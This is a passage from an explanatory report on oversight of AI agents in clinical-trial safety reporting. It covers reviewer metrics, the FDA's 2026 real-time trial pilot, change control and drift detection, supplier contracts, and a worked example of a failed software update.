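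Finding one missed event can help the hospital find others. If a reader sees that the agent missed "liver inflammation", the hospital can search every unflagged note for that phrase in minutes.

### Measures of whether review is working

The override rate is the share of the agent's outputs that reviewers change or reject. If a physician changes only 2% of drafts, the agent may be excellent or the physician may have stopped reading them. The sponsor can find out which by having someone else check a sample of the agent's original drafts against the hospital notes. If the check finds important errors in 10% of them, the physician is missing at least four out of five drafts that contain such errors.

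A high override rate can be just as misleading, because reviewers who exercise independent judgment may still reject good advice, to the patient's disadvantage. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 alerts from a language model and rated about 92% of its outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

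Counting the words reviewers edit doesn't show whether they edited the right parts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted notes, in which 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented details, and clinicians edited a median of 9% of the text. In a safety report, replacing "hepatic enzyme increased" with "acute hepatic failure" changes only a few words but determines whether the sponsor reports the case.

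Reading time is most useful for spotting approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the draft. A 900-word narrative takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a signature after 40 seconds needs an explanation. A long reading time is much weaker evidence of careful review. In the model log, the physician had the liver-failure draft open for 35 minutes, but she could have spent 20 of them on the phone about another patient. Staff who know they are being timed can also leave the window open. The sponsor should still take times from the software rather than rely on people's memories. Lu and colleagues report that the model cut review time by about half, but their chart of the reviewers' own estimates shows a fall of only a third, from 15 minutes to 10.

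Planted errors measure detection most directly, but the result depends heavily on who reviews them and how hard they are to spot. Suppose five reviewers together catch all 29 planted errors, but the weakest reviewer saw only three. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would still catch all three 12.5% of the time, so the perfect total could hide someone who needs help. Results by type of error matter too, because a reviewer who notices every wrong date may still approve every draft that omits virus tests.

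## Reporting safety signals to the regulator as they arise

The reviews and signatures described so far all happen before a regulator hears of an event. In a real-time clinical trial, agreed safety and outcome signals go to the regulator as they arise, so the FDA may learn of a hospital admission before the sponsor's safety physician has opened the case. The FDA announced the first two such trials on 28 April 2026. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an earlier-stage (phase 1b) trial in people with small cell lung cancer.

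The FDA met each sponsor beforehand to settle which signals the trial would report, but did not list them in its announcement. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave fevers, hospital admissions and changes in tumour size as examples.

Makary also said that key signals can take years to reach the FDA. That is true of full trial results, which sponsors analyse and submit at the end of each phase, but sponsors must already report life-threatening suspected reactions within seven days. A live feed might save several days in a case like the woman's liver failure. It could save months for events that never qualify for an expedited report, such as a run of mildly abnormal liver tests that the FDA would otherwise first see in an annual report.

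### From the hospital record to the FDA reviewer

In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the TRAVERSE sites, told Schell that staff normally copy data from the hospital record into a separate system for the sponsor, which combines the data and later sends them to the FDA. In a real-time trial, the data can go out as soon as someone enters them in the hospital record.

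The technology company Paradigm Health runs the connection for both trials. From the descriptions by Paradigm Health (2026) and the FDA, the data take this route:

1. Hospital staff record a result or write a note.
2. Paradigm's software takes data directly from the electronic health record and other sources, including unstructured ones such as free text.
3. The software compares the data with data points and reporting criteria that the FDA has defined.
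4. If the data meet the criteria, the software sends the signal to the sponsor and the FDA, along with the data needed for a regulatory decision.
5. FDA reviewers view the signal in a cloud system.

Paradigm calls its platform "AI-powered" but describes the comparison in step 3 only as algorithmic. A fixed rule could detect a temperature above 38.5 °C, but finding a diagnosis in a doctor's note probably takes a language model. Paradigm does not specify whether it uses one here. Its public account also does not mention anyone confirming a signal before the software sends it, though the hospitals or sponsors may have added such a check.

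The FDA reported that it had "received and validated" signals from the AstraZeneca trial, and that this showed the technical framework was feasible. It did not explain what validation involved. Reviewers may have compared the signals with hospital notes, or just confirmed that complete data arrived in the right format. Only the first check would show whether the signals were medically correct.

None of this amounts to an autonomous agent that files safety reports. The impression that it does may come from Vid Desai, a former chief information officer at the FDA. *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) reports his view that the initiative aims to place AI agents inside health records to report safety signals directly to regulators. Neither the FDA nor Paradigm described such agents when they announced the two trials.

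The feed also contains less information than the patient's chart. Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026) reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said the agency was not seeking raw patient records. That protects privacy but leaves a reviewer with little context. If the signal is a hospital admission, the reviewer may have to ask the sponsor the reason for it, and the sponsor may have to ask the site.

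### Whether a live feed counts as a safety report

A feed does not by itself replace the IND safety report. To replace it, the sponsor would probably need to agree on the format or frequency of reporting in advance with the director of the FDA's review division, as section 312.32 allows. The FDA could have reached such an agreement in its meetings with AstraZeneca and Amgen, but it did not mention one in its announcement. Without an agreement, the sponsor still has to file every safety report in addition to providing the feed.

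An agreement would also cover only part of the sponsor's duty. The provision concerns the format and frequency of reports, so the sponsor must still report the same events and judge whether the drug may have caused them. A signal that a patient has a fever does not include that judgement. The sponsor must also inform the other investigators who are giving the drug, whereas Paradigm describes sending signals only to the sponsor and the FDA. An American division director cannot waive the report that the psoriasis trial's sponsor must submit to the European database.

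Suppose the psoriasis trial had a feed, and one of its agreed signals was raised liver enzymes together with bilirubin above twice the normal limit. The Ohio laboratory posts the woman's results at 21:40 on Saturday 17 October, and the software sends the FDA the signal a few minutes later. When the sponsor files its safety report on Thursday, the FDA has two records of the same woman, and a reviewer who cannot link them might count two liver injuries. The software and the safety database should therefore use the same case number.

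The feed could also bring the deadline forward. The seven-day report was due on Monday 26 October without a feed. With one, the sponsor received the blood results on Saturday, so an inspector could argue that the report was due two days earlier. The sponsor could reply that two laboratory values are not yet information about a life-threatening event. Counting from Saturday is still safer, so the sponsor needs weekend cover.

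### The FDA's questions about a wider pilot

The day after announcing the two trials, the FDA asked for advice on a larger programme in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). The request covers AI for recruitment, dose selection and safety monitoring, among other uses, and imposes no duties. The FDA presented it to the press as the next step for real-time trials, but the notice does not contain the phrase "real-time" or any discussion of IND safety reports.

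Several of the questions would apply to any safety agent. For example, the FDA asks how to measure the time taken to detect a safety signal and to respond to it. These need separate measurements, because a pilot that measured only detection would count a case as a success even if the response was late. In the model log, the agent detected the liver failure within minutes of opening the note, but nobody opened the alert for 34 hours over the weekend.

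It is also unclear how to assess AI's effect on adverse event rates, because better detection raises the recorded rate even if no more patients are harmed. The FDA suggests historical controls as one possible comparison, but a drug tested with AI monitoring could then look more dangerous than older drugs whose trials relied on staff alone. The same distortion could arise within the psoriasis trial if the Ohio site had a feed and the Spanish site did not.

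The FDA also asks how to detect and reduce model drift, a change in a model's performance over time, which can happen when, for example, doctors start using a new note template. Drift is a particular problem in a live feed because a fall in the number of signals could mean that the drug is safer than expected or that the software has stopped detecting events. Comparing the feed with the serious events that investigators report themselves would help show which explanation is correct.

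The FDA asks about trustworthiness, including what evidence would show that a system is valid and reliable in a trial and how to judge its fairness across patient groups. It wants measures of transparency that work for both commercial systems and those that sponsors build. The agency also intends to apply its 2025 draft guidance on AI, so the context of use and the risk grade would probably matter in the pilot too.

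### What industry and academics asked for

*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals replied. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, could not tell whether the FDA mainly wanted to advance real-time trials or to promote AI. It pointed out that a sponsor could share data in real time without AI. It also asked whether "real-time data" meant raw health records, uncleaned trial data, or data that the sponsor had checked against the source and released. These options balance speed and reliability differently.

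BIO also asked how the FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides autonomously. One system can do both. In the route Paradigm describes, software appears to determine that a result meets the criteria and then sends it, while FDA staff decide how to respond. A single label such as "decision support" would hide the automated transmission. The FDA could instead ask sponsors to classify each step by whether it goes ahead without human action.

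PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked the FDA to hold its own AI to the standards it expects of industry. Under this proposal, the FDA would document why each tool was credible for its purpose, control changes to it, and have a person review its output before it influenced a regulatory decision. The request is partly persuasive, because if an error in an FDA model's analysis of a data feed led the agency to pause a trial, patients could lose access to a useful drug and the sponsor would have no way to examine the model. But the same risk-based reasoning would justify lighter controls on an FDA tool that only summarises documents.

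The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy questioned whether the proposed three to six months would be long enough. The earlier calculation for testing an agent supports this concern. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, an agent would have to detect 59 serious events with no misses. The psoriasis trial has 120 serious events a year, so it would need about six months to produce that many, and a small early-phase trial would usually need longer. Duke-Margolis also cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed.

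The Milken Institute (2026), a think tank, feared that real-time reporting might remain limited to the best-resourced sponsors. Sponsors also have little choice of supplier. Paradigm Health (2026) calls itself the sole technology provider for the initiative, and Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA launches pilot for real time clinical trials* reports that every trial in the initiative will use Paradigm's platform.

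### Where the pilot stands

The FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July 2026 and choose participants in August. After a request for more time, the FDA (2026) extended the comment period by a month, to 29 June. It does not appear to have published a list of participants since. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's survey of federal trial initiatives published on 3 November, names only AstraZeneca and Amgen in its entry on real-time trials. Schell adds that nobody has yet shown that real-time reporting shortens drug development.

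The Expedited IND Pilot, for which the FDA (2026) began accepting applications in September, is easily confused with the real-time trials programme but is separate from it. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* describes public interest in the Expedited IND Pilot, so it is not evidence of progress on real-time trials.

The initiative has also lost its main advocates. Makary resigned in May, and Walsh left soon after the announcement. Schell wrote in June that no new champion had emerged. Makary's temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. His successor is Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who has held the acting post before. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts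 now expect no permanent commissioner during the current presidential term. Further delay seems likely because the FDA assigned the pilot to an official in the commissioner's office. A sponsor cannot count on joining the pilot, but it can still propose a feed to its own review division.

In Europe, the EMA set up DARWIN EU, a network that uses similar records to study how medicines perform in ordinary use. It connects to health records, patient registries, insurance claims and hospital databases. Borfitz reports that Kevin Bugin, head of global regulatory policy at Amgen, sees it as a model for what might replace voluntary reports on marketed drugs, perhaps in a decade. DARWIN EU offers no alternative to the European safety report, because it produces evidence about medicines across large populations. The FDA's feed, by contrast, sends signals from a particular trial while that trial is running.

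### How many more events a feed might find

Borfitz reports Desai's estimate that automated reporting by agents could register 95% of adverse events, compared with 3% to 5% today, but cites no study for either figure. The 3% to 5% probably describes voluntary reports on marketed drugs. Desai was discussing trials and marketed drugs together, but so low a rate would be implausible for serious events in a trial, because investigators must report them and staff see participants regularly. Trial staff do miss events, and an agent could find some of them, but the possible gain in trials is far smaller than a rise from 3% to 5% up to 95%.

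For marketed drugs, a rise from 3–5% to 95% would mean roughly 19 to 32 times as many reports, even without false alarms. Desai expects "many, many false positives". He thinks the FDA is good at dealing with them, but sponsors have to deal with them too. M. Khair ElZarrad, a former FDA policy official who spoke on the same panel, said that sponsors must still combine the data from all their trials of a drug and evaluate the signals, preferably before the agency raises a concern.

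### Unverified data and repeated looks

In the liver-failure case, the hospital did not record the woman's paracetamol use until Sunday morning. With a feed, the FDA could have had a record overnight that pointed to the tablet and omitted paracetamol, the main alternative explanation. Routine care would cause simpler mistakes, such as treating a cancer patient's planned admission for an infusion as a sign that something had gone wrong.

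Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, report seeing many cases where raw data gave an inaccurate picture because of recording errors or other events that affected the outcome. They are lawyers who help drug companies prepare for FDA meetings, so they have an interest in keeping those meetings, but their point about data does not depend on that interest. Sarah Moeller, an inspection consultant quoted by Schell, adds that sending data quickly does not ensure that anyone has monitored or queried them, or that patients gave proper consent.

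Checking data too often can produce false alarms even when the data are accurate. Suppose the tablet has no effect on the heart, and a reviewer compares the two treatment groups with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is used. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks at the accumulating data, and about 25% after 20. Checking more kinds of event also raises the chance. A single look at 20 unrelated kinds gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

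Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each early look. A real harm then takes longer to cross the threshold, which reduces the speed the feed was meant to provide.

Reacting early is especially risky when a safety signal rests on only a few events. With two equal groups and a harmless tablet, the first three heart attacks in the psoriasis trial would all occur in people taking the tablet one time in eight, and a reviewer who saw this might want to stop the trial. The earlier example of 11 heart attacks on the tablet and 3 on placebo is much stronger evidence, because if the tablet were harmless, 11 or more of the 14 would occur in the tablet group only about 3% of the time. However, some of the later heart attacks might have been preventable if the reviewer had acted before those numbers accumulated.

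Liver failure is different because a single case can justify action. A sensible first feed would therefore send a short list of such events promptly and leave heart attacks, infections and other common illnesses to scheduled analyses.

### Keeping the blind

Tobolowsky and Valentine ask how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor that does not know which participants are taking the drug. The first two trials may not help answer this question, since early cancer trials are often open-label, so everyone knows which treatment each participant receives. The psoriasis trial is double-blind, and a feed could undermine the blinding even if it never transmitted treatment assignments.

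If FDA staff knew the allocation and asked the sponsor for details of 11 of the 14 heart attacks, the sponsor could guess that those 11 people were taking the tablet. Asking the same questions about all 14 would avoid this. Outcomes can also reveal the treatment. A participant whose skin clears within a few weeks is probably on the tablet, so sponsor staff who saw her skin scores beside her side effects could begin to work out which side effects the tablet causes. They might then judge the next case differently. The sponsor's blinded staff should therefore receive the safety signals without the outcome data.

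### The data monitoring committee and the FDA

Tobolowsky and Valentine point out that if the FDA watches a live comparison of the treatment groups, it takes on a role similar to the data monitoring committee's. The committee might then look at three heart attacks and advise the sponsor to continue, while an FDA reviewer asks the sponsor to stop giving the tablet. The committee only advises, but the sponsor would have to comply if the FDA ordered a hold. An informal question from a reviewer is harder to handle, because a nervous sponsor might treat it as an order and stop the trial on weak evidence.

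Tobolowsky and Valentine also ask what happens to the sponsor's duties if the FDA knows more than the sponsor. Paradigm's software sends signals to both, so the FDA would not necessarily have more data from the trial itself, but it may hold other companies' confidential results for similar drugs. Nothing in section 312.32 transfers the sponsor's duties to the FDA when the agency receives a signal. A sponsor that waited for the FDA to react to the liver results could miss its own deadline.

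### What to agree in writing before opening a feed

No regulation lists the terms of such an agreement. The following suggestions for the psoriasis trial are based on the problems above. Some belong in an agreement with the FDA, and others in the protocol, the committee's charter or the contracts with the hospitals and the software supplier.

| Point to settle | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Safety reports | The sponsor keeps filing them unless the division director has agreed in writing to a specific change |
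| Signals | The protocol gives exact laboratory limits and diagnoses, and excludes planned admissions |
| Checking | A clinician on call confirms or corrects each signal within four hours; after that the software sends it marked "unconfirmed" |
| Corrections | They carry the original case number and go to everyone who received the signal |
| Deadlines | The sponsor counts from its own receipt of the signal, including at weekends |
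| Blinding | Named people outside the trial team handle treatment data, and the FDA's questions cover similar cases in both groups |
| Monitoring committee | It sees any comparison of the groups no later than the FDA does, and the FDA contacts it before requesting a change unless the danger is immediate |
| FDA response | A named reviewer reads signals at stated times, and states whether a message is a question or an order |
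| The FDA's own AI | The agency discloses any model that analyses the feed, and a person reviews its output before the agency acts |
| Publication | The FDA keeps individual signals confidential and does not release unverified ones |

The FDA may refuse some of these terms, and none of them could limit its power to stop a dangerous trial. If the agency refuses to contact the committee first, for example, the sponsor can still require in the charter that the committee meet within a day of any FDA request.

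The feed mainly protects the other participants, since the woman with liver failure is already in hospital and a message to the FDA does not treat her. The four-hour check brings back some of the delay that the feed is supposed to remove, but participants take the tablet once a day, so the check would rarely affect more than one dose. A clinician could use the time to find the paracetamol or discover that a laboratory had mixed up two samples.

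BIO asked whether sponsors should disclose their use of AI in consent forms. For a live feed, the form should explain that software will search participants' hospital records and send some findings to the FDA, but that the FDA is not supervising their care. A participant who thinks the FDA is monitoring her blood results might wait to hear from it instead of calling her doctor.

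## Controlling changes, suppliers and failures

A sponsor approves one version of the agent that was tested on records like those in the sponsor's trial. A year later, the supplier may have replaced the model, staff may have reworded the instructions, and hospitals in new countries may have joined the trial. The sponsor has to know what has changed, decide what to test again, and be able to do the work without the agent in the meantime.

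The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI calls this work "life cycle maintenance". It recommends a plan that names the performance measures, how often to check them and what triggers a retest. How much a change matters depends on the model's risk grade and how much its performance changes. After a large change, the company may have to repeat parts of its original testing.

The FDA wrote this advice for drug factories. Manufacturers follow the rules for approved products when they report changes that affect a model's performance, but those rules don't cover a drug still in trials. The closest trial rule, section 312.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a protocol amendment for changes that significantly affect participants' safety, such as dropping a safety test. If the psoriasis protocol names the agent as the way the trial monitors blood results, removing the agent could require an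 amendment. E6(R3), the good clinical practice guideline, applies directly to trials and advises sponsors to validate system changes according to risk.

### Which changes need a new test

No regulator has published a list of changes for safety agents, so the grading below is a suggestion. A partial retest covers the tasks the change could affect, plus a quick check of the others. Full revalidation repeats all the tests run before live use.

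| What changes | Log entry only | Partial retest | Full revalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | A minor update that the supplier describes | A new model, or an update the supplier won't describe |
| Instructions | Text that only staff see, such as a screen heading | "Liver inflammation" joins the terms for hepatitis | A new definition of a serious event |
| Tools | A renewed password | A new version of the laboratory connection | A tool that lets the agent write its own questions to sites |
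| Coding dictionary | None | A new release of MedDRA | A different dictionary |
| Protocol and safety information | A new contact number | Liver failure joins the list of expected reactions | The trial adds a second drug |
| Patients and sites | More participants at a tested hospital | A new hospital with the same language and records system | A new language, or a new group such as children |

A log entry alone is enough only for changes that leave the language model's input the same, because even a small rewording can alter the model's answers in unexpected places.

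In a retest, the sponsor should compare the old and new versions record by record. Both might find 190 of 200 serious events, but the new version could find six more infections and miss six cases of hepatitis that the old one found. Overall sensitivity would be unchanged, but the new version would be worse for a drug that may damage the liver.

The sponsor should also compare each new version with the one it first approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 90% without any update failing its test.

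Makers of AI medical devices can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the intended changes and how the maker will test them. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) describes the agency's August 2025 guidance on these plans. The guidance doesn't apply to a trial agent, but a sponsor could write a similar plan and bring it to its FDA meeting.

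Many software companies use continuous deployment, in which they release small changes automatically once they pass a set of tests. CIOMS treats continuous deployment as part of a system's validity and robustness, and version control as part of governance and accountability. A workable arrangement for a trial agent is for the supplier to develop continuously but release new versions to the trial only after the sponsor approves them. One version number should cover the model, instructions, tools, dictionary and safety information together, because a change to any of them can alter a report.

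### Detecting drift when outcomes arrive late

Performance can also fall even if nobody has changed the agent. The FDA uses "data drift" for a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might start reporting bilirubin in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, which makes every number about 17 times larger. The correct decision about a hospital note can also change while the note stays the same, for example when the sponsor adds liver failure to its list of expected reactions.

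Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a real case in which a manufacturer used an AI tool to grade the risk of production faults, and its quality team approved each grade. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site's faults were always graded medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Without words such as "sterile" to rely on, the tool graded some serious faults too low. Because each grade had looked plausible by itself, a sponsor should also compare its agent's results by site, language and type of event.

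The most direct measure of drift is sensitivity, but recent figures are too high because missed events take time to surface. Suppose 20 serious events occur in October and the agent flags 16. At the end of the month, staff know of only one of the four it missed, so sensitivity appears to be 16 out of 17, or 94%. By January, they have learned of the other three through clinic visits and letters from other hospitals, and the figure is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A sponsor that compared October's early figure with July's complete one could miss a real decline. It should calculate each month's sensitivity after the same delay, such as 90 days.

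It also needs faster warnings, although none of them measures sensitivity in live use:

- A nightly test. The agent reads about 60 old records with known answers through the live connections. This should reveal most harmful changes to the model, instructions or tools by morning, but not a change in the patients.
- Counts of what arrives. Software tracks the number of documents from each hospital, the units of laboratory results and the share of missing values.
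- Counts of what the agent flags, by site and type of event.
- A separate check. Ordinary software looks for hospital admissions and abnormal blood results, and staff ask why the agent missed any of them.

Counting flags is a slow way to detect a fault that affects rare events. If the agent normally flags raised liver enzymes once every two days on average, and the flags arrive at random, it has a 61% chance of raising none on a given day and about a 5% chance of raising none for six days (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). If the flags stopped because of a fault, an alarm set at the 5% level would therefore take six days to go off, while the nightly test could find the fault in one day.

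### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

The most detailed draft text on controlling AI after approval comes from manufacturing. *Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), written jointly by European inspectors and PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates. The annex would put the model, the system around it and the whole working process under change control. The company would have to assess every change and fully justify any decision not to retest. It would also have to monitor performance, check for drift in the input data and have measures to detect unauthorised changes.

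The draft covers only models that stay fixed in use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that keep learning, models whose answers vary, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical work, a qualified person must ensure the output is suitable. By analogy, the ban would cover an agent that helps decide whether to report a liver failure to regulators.

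Error rates seem a better basis for a decision than the type of model. The case for the ban is that a test shows less about a system that may respond differently to the same input next time, but a model that always gives the same answer can also make the same mistake every time.

European regulators are reconsidering the ban. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* reports that the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and that the agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on safeguards. The agency asked experts how these could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to generative AI regardless.

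Annex 22 is not yet in force. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft on 4 November. ECA's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* gives the end of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of regulators, put publication in early 2027.

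Even the final version will apply to trials only by analogy, because it covers the manufacture of medicines. Hospital notes can contain almost anything, so their contents are much harder to describe in advance than what a factory camera will see. An annex on computer systems for good clinical practice, also mentioned in the minutes, should be more relevant to a trial agent. A mature draft is due in late 2026.

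PIC/S's draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which means the company has to know how well that process performed. This requirement is worth adopting now. Few sponsors could say what share of serious events their own staff miss, and the silent run before live use is a good opportunity to measure it.

### Who answers for an agent the sponsor has bought

Buying an agent does not transfer the sponsor's duties to the supplier. Section 312.52 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is binding, lets a sponsor transfer some or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation, a company that runs parts of a trial for the sponsor. The transfer must be in writing, and any obligation the document does not describe stays with the sponsor. The organisation must follow the rules for the duties it accepts, and the FDA can take the same action against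 it as against a sponsor.

If the psoriasis sponsor licenses the agent and its own staff use it, the sponsor is responsible for a late report, because the supplier has provided software but accepted no legal duty. A contractor becomes responsible to the FDA for reporting if it runs the agent, assesses the cases and accepts the reporting duty in writing. A software licence in which the supplier promises only "regulatory compliance" does not transfer any specific duty.

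European law is stricter for the sponsor, which may delegate tasks by written contract under Article 71 of the trial regulation but remains responsible, particularly for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. Under E6(R3), the sponsor also remains responsible and should oversee important work that a service provider subcontracts. This oversight matters because the agent's supplier probably rents its model from an AI company, which runs it in another company's data centre, and the sponsor may have a contract only with the supplier.

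At the hospital, the investigator remains responsible for the work she delegates. A hospital that buys its own agent needs a similar contract, and the sponsor should ask to see the parts that affect the trial.

### Terms to put in the contract

No regulation gives model wording for these contracts. The terms below are inferred from the duties to keep records, oversee suppliers and report on time.

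| Subject | What the supplier should agree to |
|---|---|
| Notice | Give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, tools or subcontractors, and install it only with the sponsor's consent |
| Urgent fixes | Telephone the sponsor before installing one |
| Pinned version | Keep the tested version unchanged, give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and keep the previous version ready to restore |
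| Test documents | Provide its own test plans and results, including failures |
| Logs | Send the sponsor and the hospital their own copies each day in an open format |
| Inspection | Admit the sponsor's auditors and regulators' inspectors, and obtain the same right from subcontractors |
| Faults | Report within 24 hours any fault that could hide or delay an event, even if another customer found it |
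| Participants' data | Use them only for the trial and never to train a model |

The clause on pinned versions must cover the whole system, because a supplier can keep the same model and still change the results by rewriting the model's instructions or replacing a tool.

Large AI companies may refuse to negotiate with a single sponsor. The agent's supplier could then use a model it can download and store. This would prevent unannounced changes and withdrawal, but the model might perform less well. Otherwise, the sponsor has to rely more on its nightly test.

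Regulators are also working on supplier oversight. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* explains that a companion revision of the manufacturing rules on computer systems would strengthen it. At its workshop, EMA asked how companies can still see changes and carry out independent audits when their AI runs in the cloud. PIC/S's draft would require a manufacturer to review the testing documents even if a supplier trained and tested the model.

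### A failed update from start to finish

In this invented failure, 12 hospitals in the psoriasis trial use the same agent. Late on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the supplier installs a new version of the tool that fetches blood results. The new version passes on only results that a laboratory marks "critical". Most raised liver enzyme results fall below that level, so they no longer reach the agent. The contract requires notice of changes to the model but does not mention tools, and the supplier tells nobody about the change.

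**Detection.** On Thursday 12 November the Ohio investigator sees a participant with itching and dark urine. She looks up the woman's blood results and finds that on Friday 6 November one liver enzyme was nine times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin was three times. The agent had flagged neither result. The total number of flags had barely changed, because the agent was still reading notes normally. An alarm for six days without a liver flag would have gone off on Monday evening. The nightly test would probably have found the fault by Wednesday 4 November if its records included liver results and passed through the new tool.

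The investigator switches off the agent at her hospital and telephones the sponsor, which asks the other 11 hospitals to do the same. All have done so by 14:00. The supplier offers to restore the old version within an hour. The sponsor first has the supplier save the failed version, its settings and its logs, which would otherwise be lost. The old version stays out of use that day because nobody yet knows whether the tool was the only thing that changed.

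When the agent is unavailable, staff do its work manually. Each hospital has about 20 participants, who generate about a dozen new documents a day. At five minutes each, these take about an hour to read. The sponsor's safety physician goes back to writing narratives herself, and a named person at each hospital covers the weekend.

Staff begin the re-reading with the blood results because ordinary software can list every abnormal value within minutes. The software finds six results from five participants that are more than three times the limit. Investigators phone all five the same day, repeat their tests and stop the tablet where the protocol requires it.

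The notes take longer to review because 12 hospitals produced about 1,300 documents in nine days, or 108 hours of reading. The agent received these notes, but staff need to reread them because it could more easily have dismissed a note that mentions only tiredness without the liver results beside it. Staff also check results from the week before the update, in case the fault began earlier.

| Participants | What staff find | What the sponsor does |
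|---|---|---|
| Woman in Ohio | Raised enzymes and bilirubin on 6 November, a pattern that can precede severe liver damage from a drug | Treats the event as serious and counts 15 days from the result, to Saturday 21 November |
| Man in Spain | Liver failure during a hospital stay that the site had reported on 5 November as a stomach infection | Files a short report on Friday 13 November |
| Three others | Mild rises without symptoms | Adds them to the trial data as non-serious events |

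**Late reports.** The Spanish case is the most difficult. The sponsor's agent drafted the narrative without any liver results, and the safety physician judged the illness unrelated to the tablet. On Friday 13 November the investigator sees the missing results and reclassifies the event as life-threatening. The seven-day deadline, measured from the original form, passed on Thursday, so on the strictest count the report is already a day late. The sponsor could argue that it first learned of the life-threatening reaction on Friday, which would give it until 20 November. It should still report at once, state when it received each piece of information and explain the delay. Before any such report, an unblinded colleague checks that each participant was taking the tablet.

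Article 52 of the European trial regulation requires the sponsor to notify the member states concerned of a serious breach within seven days of becoming aware of it. A serious breach is a violation of the regulation or protocol that is likely to significantly affect participants' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data. If the protocol required someone to check every liver result within 24 hours, this failure probably qualifies, and the notice is due by Thursday 19 November. If the sponsor also suspends dosing as an urgent safety measure, Article 54 sets a separate seven-day limit for reporting the suspension.

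US drug trial rules impose no general duty to report breaches to the FDA. However, Section 312.66 requires investigators to promptly report any unanticipated problem involving risk to participants to their ethics committee, and nine days of unseen liver results would probably count. The sponsor would be wise to tell the FDA's review division too, because the agency will otherwise learn of the failure from an unexplained late report. The data monitoring committee also needs the five cases.

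**Restarting.** E6(R3) expects a sponsor to find the root cause of a failure this serious and to confirm that its remedy works. Here, reasonable conditions for switching the agent back on would be:

1. The supplier explains the fault and documents everything else that changed.
2. The corrected version finds all of at least 59 separate cases of raised liver enzymes through the live connection, which supports a sensitivity of 95%. The six missed results don't count towards the 59, because the supplier used them to make the repair.
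3. A record-by-record comparison shows no important losses on other events.
4. The nightly test and the alarm for missing flags are working, and the contract covers changes to tools.
5. The people in charge of the agent at the sponsor and at each hospital approve the restart in writing.

The sponsor could restart at one hospital and keep the manual checks there for two weeks. All 12 hospitals together produce only about seven raised results in that time, so one hospital may well have none. Like the silent run, this period would test the connection more than the sensitivity.

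Ordinary software should keep checking liver results after the restart, because a separate check would have caught this failure on the first abnormal result.

### The file to have ready for an inspector

No regulation prescribes this list, but a sponsor that keeps these items together can answer most questions an inspector is likely to ask about the agent.

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Signed permissions statement, risk grade for each task, and the access settings that enforce the limits |
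| Whether it worked before use | Test plan with limits set in advance, results with confidence intervals, report on the silent run |
| Which version ran on any date | Register of models, instructions, tools, dictionaries and safety information |
| What has changed | Change log with the grade of each change, the retest results or the reason for not retesting, and the approval |
| Whether it still works | Nightly test results, sensitivity by site after 90 days, and each alarm with the response to it |
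| Who made the clinical decisions | Signed assessments, the safety surveillance plan, and results from planted errors |
| What happened in a case | Audit trail, source documents, drafts, submitted file and the regulator's acceptance message |
| Who is responsible for each duty | Supplier contracts, written transfers of duties, list of subcontractors, audit reports |
| How the sponsor handled failures | Timeline, list of records reread, late reports, notices to regulators and ethics committees, root cause, approval to restart |
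| How work continues without the agent | Cover rota, manual procedure, and the record of the last practice run |
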